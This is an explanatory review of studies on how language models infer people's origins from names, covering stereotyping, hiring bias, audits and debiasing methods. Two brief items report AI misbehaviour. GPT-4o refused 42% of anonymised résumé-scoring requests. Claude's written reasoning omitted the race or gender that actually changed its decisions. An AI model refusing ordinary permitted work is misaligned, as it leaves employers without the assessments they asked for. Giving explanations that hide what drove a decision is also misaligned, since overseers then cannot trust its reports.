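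The choice of cue could also reverse the apparent direction of bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same happened for gender, also in eight of the nine. A single cue gave the opposite direction from most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

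These figures show the direction of each difference but not its size, and with millions of prompts even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. When names were the cue, outcomes were close to equal. Results for names rarely differed in direction from the majority of cues, and never did for gender. But the study's charts treat the three lists of names as separate cues. If the comparison did too, the results for names were part of that majority.

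One reason for the disagreements is that some cues barely signal the group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race, it identified users with typically Black names as Black in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, and users who explicitly stated that they were Black in 99%. The race a model inferred generally predicted its advice better than the race the cue was meant to signal. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239, compared with $238 for the intended race. When names have little effect, the model may therefore have failed to recognise the group rather than treated groups equally.

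Cues to a user's group also carry other information. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of an earlier conversation predicted a model's advice much better than the user's group did. Where groups differed significantly in the salaries that models recommended, the largest gap averaged about $360, while individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. A name has less content than a conversation, but it can also suggest age, class or religion along with origin.

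This criticism weakens Pawar and colleagues' main finding less than it would weaken a general claim about bias. The mere presence of a name can't explain why Japanese names lead to Japanese suggestions and Korean names to Korean ones. Chatbots also receive names in ordinary use, so their effect matters even if another cue would have a different effect. But the finding doesn't show how a model would treat a Korean user whose name it hasn't been given.

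None of these comparisons used names to signal a country of origin. Researchers could test this by repeating the questions about food and clothing while giving the model only a name, only a statement of where the user grew up, or both. The most informative cases would be those where the two point to different countries, such as a user called Min-jun who says he grew up in São Paulo. If the model still suggested mainly Korean dishes, it would be giving his name more weight than better evidence about him.

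## Stereotypes and unequal judgements set off by names

A model that infers someone's origin from their name may also apply a stereotype about that origin, or judge the person differently because of it. Following Barocas and colleagues (2017), *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of AI-generated images, divides such harms into two kinds. Representational harm comes from portraying a group in a way that demeans, oversimplifies or erases it. Allocative harm comes from giving a group fewer jobs or loans, lower grades, or less of some other good. Stories in which every Kenyan is a helpless patient do representational harm even if no Kenyan loses a job because of them. A hiring tool that gives Kenyans lower scores does allocative harm only once an employer acts on the scores.

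### Swapping nationality words for names

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) is a widely used test of stereotypes. Many of its questions can't be answered from the text. In one, an estate agent is selling an Indian family's home and an Iraqi family's home, and the model must say which home is hard to sell because it smells. The correct answer is "unknown". In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) replaced the benchmark's 68 nationality words with typical first names, so this question became one about Santhosh's family and Hussein's family. They chose five female and five male names for each nationality and drew from them at random three times, which gave 9,240 prompts. They tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them released in 2024, on both versions.

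Their bias score starts from the direction in which a model's answers lean:

lean = (2 × answers that match the stereotype − all answers except "unknown") / all answers except "unknown"

The lean is 1 if all of these answers match the stereotype, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do. For questions with no answer in the text, the researchers multiply the lean by the error rate:

bias score = error rate × lean

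GPT-4o wrongly picked someone in 5.0% of such questions when they used nationality words, or 50 per 1,000. Its lean of 0.676 means that about 42 of those 50 answers matched the stereotype and 8 went against it. The bias score is the error rate times the lean, 0.050 × 0.676, or about 0.034 (the published figure is 0.035, probably because of rounding). With names, GPT-4o made 34 errors per 1,000 questions, of which about 20 matched the stereotype and 14 went against it. Its lean was 0.156, so the bias score is 0.034 × 0.156, or about 0.005 (published as 0.006).

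| Model | Errors, nationality words | Errors, names | Lean, nationality words | Lean, names | Bias score, nationality words | Bias score, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.676 | 0.156 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 14.3% | 0.541 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.8% | 11.6% | 0.597 | 0.295 | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| Claude Haiku | 61.9% | 59.4% | 0.469 | 0.152 | 0.290 | 0.091 |
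| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5% | 6.4% | 0.479 | 0.185 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | 14.8% | 0.351 | 0.182 | 0.057 | 0.027 |

Claude Haiku's bias score fell from 0.290 with nationality words to 0.091 with names, although it made almost as many errors with names. The score fell because fewer of those errors matched the stereotype. The share dropped from 73% with nationality words to 58% with names, much closer to the 50% expected from random guessing.

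With nationality words, each company's larger model made fewer errors than its smaller one, but a greater share of those errors matched the stereotype. Pelosio and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to stereotypes when they are wrong. With names, the larger model has a clearly greater share of stereotyped errors only for Claude. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is within the variation between runs, and the two Gemini models have about the same share. Even the result for nationality words may partly reflect which questions the larger models still get wrong. If a larger model correctly answers "unknown" to most questions, its few errors may be on those where the stereotype is strongest.

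BBQ also has versions of each question in which the text reveals the answer. On these, every model was right at least 94% of the time and no bias score exceeded 0.03. Stereotypes therefore affected the models' responses mainly when the text did not reveal the answer.

### Less prejudice or less recognition

The lower scores with names have two possible explanations. A model may infer that Hussein is probably Iraqi but be less likely to apply a stereotype about Iraqis to him. Or it may not have linked the name to Iraq, since Hussein is common in many countries. Similarly, the British names in the test included Noah and Oliver, which are also among the most popular boys' names in the United States. Pelosio and colleagues didn't measure which nationality the models inferred from each name, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

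A rough calculation shows how much poor recognition could explain. If a recognised name had the same effect as a nationality word, and an unrecognised name had none, GPT-4o would have recognised the names in 23% of its errors (0.156 / 0.676), and Claude Sonnet in 49%. These shares are believable, because even with surnames GPT-4o identified the right country for 54% of academics and 70% of Seboe's invented people. The models could therefore be just as prejudiced as they are with nationality words, but fail to recognise the nationality from the name. The calculation is rough because a model could also apply a stereotype about Arabs without identifying which Arab country a name suggests.

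The remedy is to ask each model, in a separate conversation, where each name comes from, then compare its bias for names it recognised with its bias for names it didn't. Tonneau and colleagues did something similar for race.

### Ranking students by name

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, gave GPT-4o-mini nothing but a student's full name and asked it to predict the student's mathematics scores, pay and career. They combined 100 first names with 50 surnames for each of five groups, which gave 5,000 names per group. These are the average predictions for boys' names:

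| Names | School mathematics score | Score in a national competition | Hourly pay as a research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | 135 | $20.40 |
| White American | 84.7 | 133 | $20.10 |
| Indian | 85.6 | 128 | $20.10 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | 122 | $18.50 |
| Thai | 79.2 | 113 | $17.90 |

Chinese names ranked first and Thai names last on every measure, including the chance of becoming a chief executive. The model suggested paying a student with a Chinese name 14% more than one with a Thai name. Many American studies would put both students in a single "Asian" category. The average school score was 84.2 for the three Asian groups and 84.7 for White names, so a study that pooled the Asian groups would have found almost no difference in school scores.

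Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo describe the three groups as East, South and Southeast Asian, but the names for each region come from only one country, so the results don't show how the model would rank Vietnamese or Filipino students.

The predictions of 113 to 135 don't reflect real group averages, even if the prompt left the model nothing else to guess from. The competition, the AMC 10, has a maximum score of 150, and most contestants get less than half of that, so the predictions are far too high for every group. A more serious limitation is that the model had no work to mark. A teacher who uses a chatbot for grading gives it an essay or a set of answers, and the name might then have less effect or none.

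The study also paired White first names with the other groups' surnames. A White first name raised the predicted school mathematics score by 1.8 points for girls with Thai surnames, and by 0.3 points for both boys with Thai surnames and girls with Chinese surnames. It lowered the predicted score by 2.1 points for boys with Chinese surnames, 1.5 for boys with Indian surnames and 0.7 for girls with Indian surnames.

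Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a Western first name helps some students escape stereotypes of Asian girls as passive, while Chinese boys and Indian students lose the benefit of a stereotype about academic talent. Nearly all these changes fit a simpler explanation, that a White first name moves the model's prediction towards its score for White students. Scores therefore rise for groups the model placed below White students and fall for groups it placed above them. The only exception among the Asian groups is the small gain for Chinese girls.

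However, the sizes of the gaps are unreliable. In the comparison with mixed names, White boys scored 81.2 in school mathematics and Thai boys 80.8, a gap of 0.4 points compared with 5.5 in the main results. In the competition, the gap fell from 20 points to 1. Both sets of results use names from the same groups, so something else, perhaps the wording of the prompt, must have had a large effect. Chinese names still came first, but Thai names were barely behind Hispanic and White ones.

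### Other languages and scripts

*Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) tested whether the ranking changes with the language of the prompt and the script of the names. A school in Bangkok, for example, would probably write its students' names in Thai script and might put its questions in Thai. The study used nine groups, adding Black American, Iranian, Jewish and Russian names, again with 5,000 names each. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, predicted each person's score in a mathematics competition and rated how authentic the person was. The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai, and the names in the Chinese and Thai prompts appeared either in Latin letters or in the script of the prompt.

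DeepSeek's mathematics ranking hardly changed across the five combinations of language and script. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second, while White, Hispanic and Black names took the last three places. GPT-4o-mini's ranking depended much more on the script. The researchers compared rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. For GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 0.94 among the three conditions with Latin letters, but 0.66 between those conditions and the two with Chinese or Thai script.

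With a Thai prompt, GPT-4o-mini ranked Chinese students first in mathematics when their names were in Latin script and sixth when the names were in Thai script. White students rose from third place to first when their names were in Chinese or Thai script.

The researchers call this "script-gated bias" and suggest that a script may bring in associations from the texts where it occurs. But Chinese names are rarely written in Thai letters, so here too GPT-4o-mini may simply not have recognised them as Chinese. Asking the model for the origin of each name in each script would test this.

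Ratings of authenticity varied more. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai people last when the prompt was in English and first when both the prompt and the names were in Thai. DeepSeek also ranked them first in that case, but fifth when the prompt was in Thai and the names were in Latin letters. Both models rated Iranians and Russians among the least authentic.

Ranks can exaggerate these shifts, because groups with nearly equal scores can change places over a fraction of a point. But some differences were large, such as DeepSeek's mathematics predictions for Black names, which were more than seven points below average in several conditions. The choice of names may also matter, since the researchers took many from the entry lists of international academic and music competitions. They accept that entrants may come from wealthier families, but expect this to affect all groups about equally.

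### Job applications that differ only in the name

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under different names. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, in the same way. He wrote 18 CVs for each of 1,920 real job advertisements from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, making 34,560 in all. The CVs for a job were identical except for the name, which suggested a gender and one of nine origins. Every CV gave the applicant's nationality as Belgian, so apart from gender, the names could indicate only ethnicity or a family's country of origin.

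GPT-3.5 rated from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite each applicant to an interview. Applicants with Dutch names averaged 67.6. Eastern European names scored 2.4 points lower, Asian names 2.2, Turkish names 1.7, Central African names 1.5 and Arab names 1.4. White American names scored 1.0 lower, which Lippens attributes at least partly to the Dutch wording of the advertisements and CVs. If the Dutch wording accounts for one point of every gap, the remaining penalty ranges from about 0.4 points for Arab names to 1.4 for Eastern European names.

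These gaps look small beside those in experiments with human recruiters. According to the research that Lippens cites, applicants from ethnic minorities get 29% fewer positive replies on average, and Arab applicants get 41% fewer. But a small gap in average scores can produce a large gap in invitations. GPT-3.5 scored 42% of applicants at exactly 70 and another 25% at exactly 50. If the whole Eastern European gap of 2.4 points came from applicants who got 50 instead of 70, it would affect 12% of them (2.4 / 20). An employer who invited everyone with at least 70 would then invite 12 fewer out of every 100, while a cutoff of 50 would make no difference.

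Lippens also found larger differences between individual names than between groups. Among Central African men, Tanguy Mangala averaged 69.7 and Gaetan Bihsinga 62.6. He takes this as a sign that specific names trigger different levels of discrimination, but chance could produce such a gap. He used 812 names, so each appeared on only about 43 CVs. An average of 43 scores has a margin of error of about four points either way. With dozens of names in each group, some pairs will differ by seven points even if the model scores them all the same way.

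### Later hiring tests

More recent experiments give less consistent results. *Invisible Filters* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini transcripts of job interviews from India and the United Kingdom, with names and places removed. Both models scored the Indian candidates lower. The researchers then put 60 Indian names into the Indian transcripts, varying gender, caste and whether the name was northern or southern. This made no significant difference, according to a summary in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026). How the Indian candidates spoke, or what they said, apparently mattered more than their names. Without an independent judgement of how good the answers were, the gap between the countries isn't proof of bias.

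Roy and colleagues tested four recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special legal protection, with other Indian surnames. On average, the surname had no significant effect. In individual cases, however, scores differed sharply for the same résumé with some of the required qualifications removed. For a job as an orthopaedic surgeon, DeepSeek gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70, although both had scored 72 with the full résumé. Other cases went the other way. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave "Sneha Yadav" 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55 for a senior legal job.

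The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so they aren't evidence of bias against either group. How to classify the surnames is also uncertain, because India classes most Yadavs as an "Other Backward Class", which is a separate category. But an average gap of zero doesn't help an applicant who gets 30 instead of 70, whatever the cause.

*Before a Human Reads the Name*, published by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues in November 2026, reports a larger test, though with older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six groups, including Arab and Asian applicants. Each version had a matching name, but also listed affiliations and, for some groups, a language. Five models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. Four of the models recognised Arab,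 Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended at least 98.5% of the time, so poor recognition can't explain weak effects for these groups.

Keita and colleagues found that differences between the groups varied from model to model, but every model estimated higher salaries for men than for women. The added affiliations and languages make the groups easy to recognise, but a difference between an Arab and an Asian applicant then can't be attributed to the name. An employer might reasonably value a second language, for example.

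Some of the disagreement between hiring studies probably comes from how researchers ask models for a judgement. Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at once. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) found that small models choosing between two American names instead favoured the first option, and that position mattered more than anything about the name. If a study always put the foreign name second, either order effect could be mistaken for a preference about origin.

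A stated country of origin can also affect a model's judgement. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT models assess applicants for immigration. Country was among the least influential factors overall, but the models still favoured German and French applicants over Polish ones.

All these experiments used test cases, not decisions about real applicants. To show that a deployed hiring tool caused harm, researchers would need records of real applicants, their scores and what the employer did next, because the employer might ignore the scores or a recruiter might correct them. Human review isn't a reliable safeguard, though, since people can adopt a model's bias. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

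### Who needs help in a model's stories

Stories show how a model portrays people when it isn't asked to make a decision about them. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500,000 short stories by five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts gave a nationality instead of a name. Each asked for a story about an American, such as a doctor who works overtime. For half of the stories, the prompt also gave the American power over someone else, such as a patient in need or a struggling student.

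Of those stories, 8,919 mentioned another nationality for the character in the weaker position and only 145 for the one in the stronger position, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. But the prompts largely produced this gap, because they specified that the stronger character was American. That character could count as foreign only by being, for example, Italian-American, while the weaker character could come from anywhere.

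The roles that different nationalities received are better evidence of stereotyping. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries by how often their people appeared in each of 150 roles. They used entropy, H, to measure the variety of roles in each group. The last column below shows 2^H, the number of equally common roles that would give the same variety.

| Countries | Most common role | Share of appearances | Equivalent number of roles |
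|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom an American software developer mentors | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% | 8 |
| Fourteen countries, including France, Japan, Brazil and Canada | Friend who learns a skill from an American | 19.5% | 19 |
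| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 25 |

Guatemalan characters in these stories were usually ill and poor, and Indian characters were usually junior programmers. In one story, a Mexican boy called Juan struggles in Spanish class until an American girl helps him. The group of countries with the most varied roles includes Mexico, Ecuador and Venezuela, so the groups don't divide neatly into rich and poor countries.

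*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that one possible cause is the later stages of training, which make a model more useful as an assistant but can narrow the range of its answers until it portrays a group in only one way.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models simply favour whichever country the prompt mentions. They had GPT-4.1 Nano write 1,500 stories for each of 195 countries, with someone from that country in the stronger position. If the model favoured every country equally, foreigners in need of help should have appeared about equally often for all of them. They appeared in 21 of the 1,500 stories with an American in the stronger position and 151 of the other 291,000, which makes them about 27 times as common in the American stories.

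The researchers also argue that the change of model made little difference, because the rate for American stories was 1.4% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 1.8% with the older models. But the 1.8% is too low, because they divided the 8,919 cases by all 500,000 stories, and only half of those had a weaker character. The comparable rate is 3.6%, so the newer model produced such characters less than half as often.

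Even as main characters, people from poorer countries got different stories. The researchers found that "bustling market" and "mango tree" were more typical of stories about characters from the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly developing countries at the United Nations, while "final exam" and "star student" were more typical of stories about characters from other countries. A mango tree is an ordinary detail in a story set in Ghana, and the method picks out the phrases that differ most between the groups, which may be rare. The pattern becomes a stereotype if the stories rarely show Ghanaian characters doing things like sitting an exam.

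Newer studies cover more models and examine plots more closely. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected over 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages, and found that harmful stereotypes adapt to the prompt's language, targeting groups prominent where it is spoken. Milbauer and Diaz (2026) developed a way to detect stories that merely put local names and places into a generic plot. Their method removes the words that distinguish one nationality's stories from another's and measures how similar the remaining text is.

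Giving models more knowledge of a culture may not be enough to fix the stories they write about it. In *TALES* (2025), people from India marked more than 2,900 misrepresentations in 540 stories about their own cultures, an average of more than five per story. The models often had the relevant facts but failed to use them, so the researchers concluded that most of these errors didn't come from missing knowledge.

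It is unclear how far these findings apply to names. A request for a story about "a student called Santhosh" might produce the same junior programmer, but only if the model associates the name with India. Repeating the prompts with names in place of countries, and checking which country the model associates with each name, would test this.

Stories can also influence decisions. In October 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had completed a pilot in which generative AI played refugees so that immigration officers could practise interviewing them. Nguyen and colleagues worry that such characters could misrepresent real asylum seekers and reinforce ideas about which of them deserve to stay. An officer who had practised on caricatures might then judge real applicants by them, turning a representational harm into an allocative one. The researchers didn't test the department's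 system and have no evidence on how its trainees later decided real cases.

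## Using inferred origins in audits, and ways to limit the harm

To check whether a hiring tool treated real applicants differently by origin, an auditor needs to know where they came from. If the records contain only names, the auditor can guess from those, so name-based inference can help expose discrimination as well as cause it.

### The case for guessing

Some countries don't collect data on ethnicity. Dasanaike names France, where the law forbids it, and Turkey, where the subject is politically sensitive. In *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar*, Hafner, Peifer and Hafner (2023) argue that guesses from names can reveal inequalities that such a "colour blind" policy leaves hidden. They cite studies that used names to compare cancer rates, trace segregation in cities and detect discrimination against minority election candidates. Guessing may be the only option for historical records,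 because nobody can ask the people in them.

Hafner and colleagues accept guessing origin from names only to describe large groups, and oppose using those guesses to draw conclusions about individuals. EthnicityEstimator, a tool based on Kandt and Longley's work with the British census, enforces this limit by requiring at least 100 names and returning only the group's overall ethnic mix.

Auditors can also classify the names in a language model's output by origin. Ming and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,041 factual questions, each with a person's name as the correct answer, and it got 33.6% right. They then used their classifier, NameBERT, to sort the correct names and GPT-4o's wrong answers into 12 groups of origin. Accuracy varied substantially between the groups and wasn't highest for English names, the largest group. The wrong names had a similar mix of origins to the correct ones, so GPT-4o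 apparently didn't fill gaps in its knowledge mainly with English names.

But errors can cancel out in these totals too, for example if GPT-4o replaced Japanese names with English ones as often as the reverse. Comparing each wrong name with the one it replaced would reveal this. Unequal accuracy doesn't prove bias, because the questions about some groups may be harder.

Other researchers use guessed origins to measure diversity. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, gave models 105 requests such as "Name some writers that inspire you". GPT-4o-mini then assigned a nationality, ethnicity and region to everyone the models named. The researchers scored the variety of nationalities, ethnicities and regions separately, using entropy, −Σ p log p, divided by its highest possible value, where p is the share of people in each group. A list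 with one nationality scores 0. With three possible nationalities, a list that is 80% American, 10% Chinese and 10% Japanese scores 0.58, and an even split scores 1.

Requests in English produced mostly Americans, and combining answers to the same request in English, Chinese and Japanese gave more variety. But an invented Chinese singer counts as much toward the score as a real one. Human checkers found fewer invented people when the request was in the language of the culture concerned.

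### How wrong guesses distort an audit

Suppose equal numbers of people from a country's majority and from a minority apply for jobs. The employer selects 50% of the majority applicants and 30% of the minority applicants. The auditor's classifier puts 20% of each group in the other one, so the measured selection rates are:

labelled majority: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

labelled minority: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

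If 20% of the people assigned to each of two origin groups actually belong to the other, a real gap of 20 points between the groups shows up as 12. An auditor who knows these error rates can recover the real gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6.

The distortion is worse when the minority is small. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants are in the minority, the classifier correctly labels 80 of them but also mislabels 180 majority applicants as minority, so most people with the minority label belong to the majority. The measured rates are 49.5% and 43.8%, a gap of less than six points.

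These calculations assume that, within each group, the employer treats people the classifier mislabels the same as those it labels correctly. That is doubtful, because a name that misleads the classifier may also mislead the employer. A minority applicant with a majority-sounding name could escape discrimination and also be counted in the majority group.

The next table returns to two groups of equal size. In every row, the true rates are 50% and 30% and the classifier mislabels 20% of each group. Only the employer's behaviour differs:

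| Who is less likely to get selected | Labelled majority | Labelled minority | Measured gap | Gap after dividing by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the minority, whatever their name | 46% | 34% | 12 points | 20 points |
| Minority applicants with minority-sounding names | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 33 points |
| Anyone with a minority-sounding name | 57% | 23% | 33 points | 56 points |

In the second row, the uncorrected gap happens to be right and the correction makes it wrong. In the third, even the uncorrected gap is too large, though it accurately measures how the employer treats names. An auditor who has only the labels and outcomes can't tell which row applies.

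A name may not reveal that someone belongs to a minority, even when decision-makers can see it. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of drivers on an online platform, notes that many visible minorities have French names. The researchers therefore also used facial recognition, which moved 2.5% of drivers with French names and 5% of those with Arabic names into the Sub-Saharan African category. Facial recognition requires photographs and adds errors of its own.

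Error rates also differ between groups. *What's in a Name?*, a summary of tests on social scientists' names, reports that the tools misclassified Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African people 55% to 80% of the time, but Korean and Vietnamese people less than 10%. An audit with these tools might measure a gap for Koreans quite well but almost miss a gap of the same size for Filipinos.

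Dasanaike advises researchers to check a small sample by hand and to be suspicious if one category is implausibly large. They should also check whether the errors are related to what they want to study. For a hiring audit, the most useful check would be to ask a sample of applicants about their origin. The auditor could then compare the selection rates of applicants the classifier got right with those of applicants it got wrong, which would distinguish the three cases in the table.

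### Reporting uncertainty

An auditor can add up the probabilities of each origin across all the names instead of giving each name a single label, which avoids counting every Y. Wang as Chinese. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) found that assigning a race only when its probability is above a cut-off undercounts Black academics in the United States and overcounts White ones.

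Using probabilities instead of labels makes estimates of group size more accurate, but not necessarily comparisons between groups. In the example with equal groups, the classifier's label is right 80% of the time. If each applicant counts as 0.8 of a person in the labelled group and 0.2 of a person in the other, the measured gaps for the three rows become 7, 12 and 20 points. This weighting gives the right answer when the employer reacts only to names. When the employer reacts only to actual group membership, the right answer comes from dividing the unweighted gap by 0.6. Neither method gives the right answer for the second row.

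A classifier can also leave a name unassigned when its confidence is low. *Science and Ethnicity* (2014), a study of computer scientists, labelled a name "other" unless the classifier's confidence in its first choice was above one third. This avoids some of the worst guesses, but the people it leaves out aren't a random sample. An audit that excludes them mostly covers people with distinctive names, whom employers may treat differently from other members of the same group.

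Auditors can also use broader groups, since merging countries into 12 groups roughly halved GPT-5's errors on academics' names. But a broad group can hide the discrimination the auditor is looking for. For example, an "Asian" average would have hidden the low scores that GPT-4o-mini predicted for students with Thai names.

A broader group isn't always easier to identify. Hafner and colleagues found that Ethnicolr, a classifier trained on Wikipedia names, recognised 85% of Japanese names but only 44% of those in its wider East Asian group. Grouping names by naming customs probably works better than grouping them by geography.

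### Training for equal accuracy

Hafner and colleagues tested whether three existing tools work equally well across ethnic groups. Their test names came from Companies House, the British business register, which records the nationality, title and birth date of 7.3 million company officers. They took about 1,000 names per ethnic group and measured recall, the share of each group that a tool identified correctly. They also built their own classifier, N2E, and trained it on the same number of names from each of eight groups. To add variety, they sometimes swapped surnames between two people in the same group.

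They summarised the inequality between groups by the average distance of each group's recall from the mean:

average deviation = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − m|

Here xᵢ is the recall for group i, m is the mean and n is the number of groups.

| Tool | African names identified | Average deviation between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| EthnicityEstimator | 37% | 23 points |
| NamePrism | 38% | 16 points |
| Ethnicolr | 33% | 16 points |
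| N2E | 77% | 8 points |

Part of N2E's lead probably comes from having learned from other names in the same register as the test names, while the other tools learned from the census, email, Twitter or Wikipedia. The labels may also favour N2E. Hafner and colleagues counted all South African nationals as African, including those of European descent. A tool that classified a South African called Botha, a common Afrikaans surname, as European would be marked wrong, while N2E could learn from the register that such names count as African.

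Equal recall also has a drawback. A classifier trained on groups of equal size behaves as if they were equally common, so it may put too many people in small groups. Suppose 2% of a company's staff are African, and a tool finds 77% of them but also wrongly labels 3% of everyone else as African. Only about a third of the people it labels as African would be African. *Rethnicity* (2021), a classifier of American names also trained on balanced data, did better than Ethnicolr on Asian, Hispanic and Black people, but its White labels were less reliable.

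Hafner and colleagues chose recall because researchers usually want to find as many members of a minority as possible. For an audit that compares selection rates, wrongly including people matters just as much. NamePrism found few of the African names, but 83% of its African labels were correct, so it could be the better tool for some audits.

### Telling the model to ignore origin

The remedies described so far improve the auditor's guess. Others try to stop a guess from affecting the decision, and the easiest is to tell the model to ignore it. The evidence on such instructions comes mostly from studies of race and gender rather than origin.

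Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in the race (Black or White) and gender suggested by the name. In simple prompts, four instructions against bias nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

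The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in Japan. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, though it narrowed the gap somewhat for GPT-4o and widened it for Llama 3.3.

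Instructions can also have side effects. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), no prompt reduced bias consistently, and asking for an explanation made models 15% less likely to hire applicants with gendered names. Employers who rely on an instruction would therefore have to test it in the exact prompt they use and retest it after every change.

### Hiding the name

Removing the name worked much better in the Japanese study. Hoffstedde and colleagues used an automatic filter that replaced every name with a placeholder, which eliminated nearly all of the gender gap. But GPT-4o declined to answer 42% of the filtered requests because the filter triggered its safety system. A company would need to catch such refusals before they were treated as rejections.

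All the applicants in that study had the surname Sato, so the study can't show whether the filter would also hide origin. Origin is probably harder to hide, because a CV also lists schools, languages and workplaces. Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to anonymised CVs and found that models favoured applicants from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly White ones. A degree from Nairobi would be at least as strong a clue to origin as those colleges are to race. In *Invisible Filters*, models scored Indian interviewees lower than British ones even without names or places.

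Deleting every such clue would also remove qualifications that an employer has good reason to consider. An employer who hides names from the model should still store them separately, because an auditor may need them later.

### Asking people

A chatbot can avoid guessing a user's origin by asking about their preferences. If it doesn't know what to suggest for dinner, it can ask what kind of food the user likes, which is more useful to know than their origin. The tool that Wang and Pan's team published similarly lets users choose which languages it draws on.

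For an audit, an employer can ask about origin on a form that neither the model nor the recruiter sees. The form should separate nationality from family origin, so that Santokh Singh Matharu could say that he is Kenyan and that his family came from India. The main drawback is missing answers. People who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and leaving them out could distort an audit as badly as guessing their origins wrongly. The auditor can still use the answers received to measure the errors of a name classifier used for everyone else.

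### Removing origin inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can try to remove the information itself. Karvonen and Marks first ran the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and averaged the activations for each. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model separates the groups. They then set every activation's position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

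v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u has length 1, v · u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the groups' average positions. If those averages are 2 and 6, b is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 2.3 both move to 4, and their components at right angles to u stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every layer and token.

The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one. The method also worked when the only clue was a college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3-12B).

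Only someone who can change a model's internal calculations can use this method, so it isn't available to a company that uses GPT-4o over the internet. Origin is also harder to remove than race or gender were in these tests, which covered only two racial groups and two genders. One direction is enough to separate two group averages, but separating the averages of 99 countries could take up to 98. Removing all of them might damage what the model knows about languages and places. Karvonen and Marks suggest extending the method to several directions at once, but didn't test this.

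Later work supports the general approach but shows that it does not always work. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) removed information related to users' display names from a model's representations of posts on question-and-answer sites. On Stack Overflow, the difference in recall between groups fell from 4.5 to 1.5 points, and the score on the main task fell from 69.7 to 68.0. On Super User, the best version of the method barely narrowed the gap, and a simpler version widened it.

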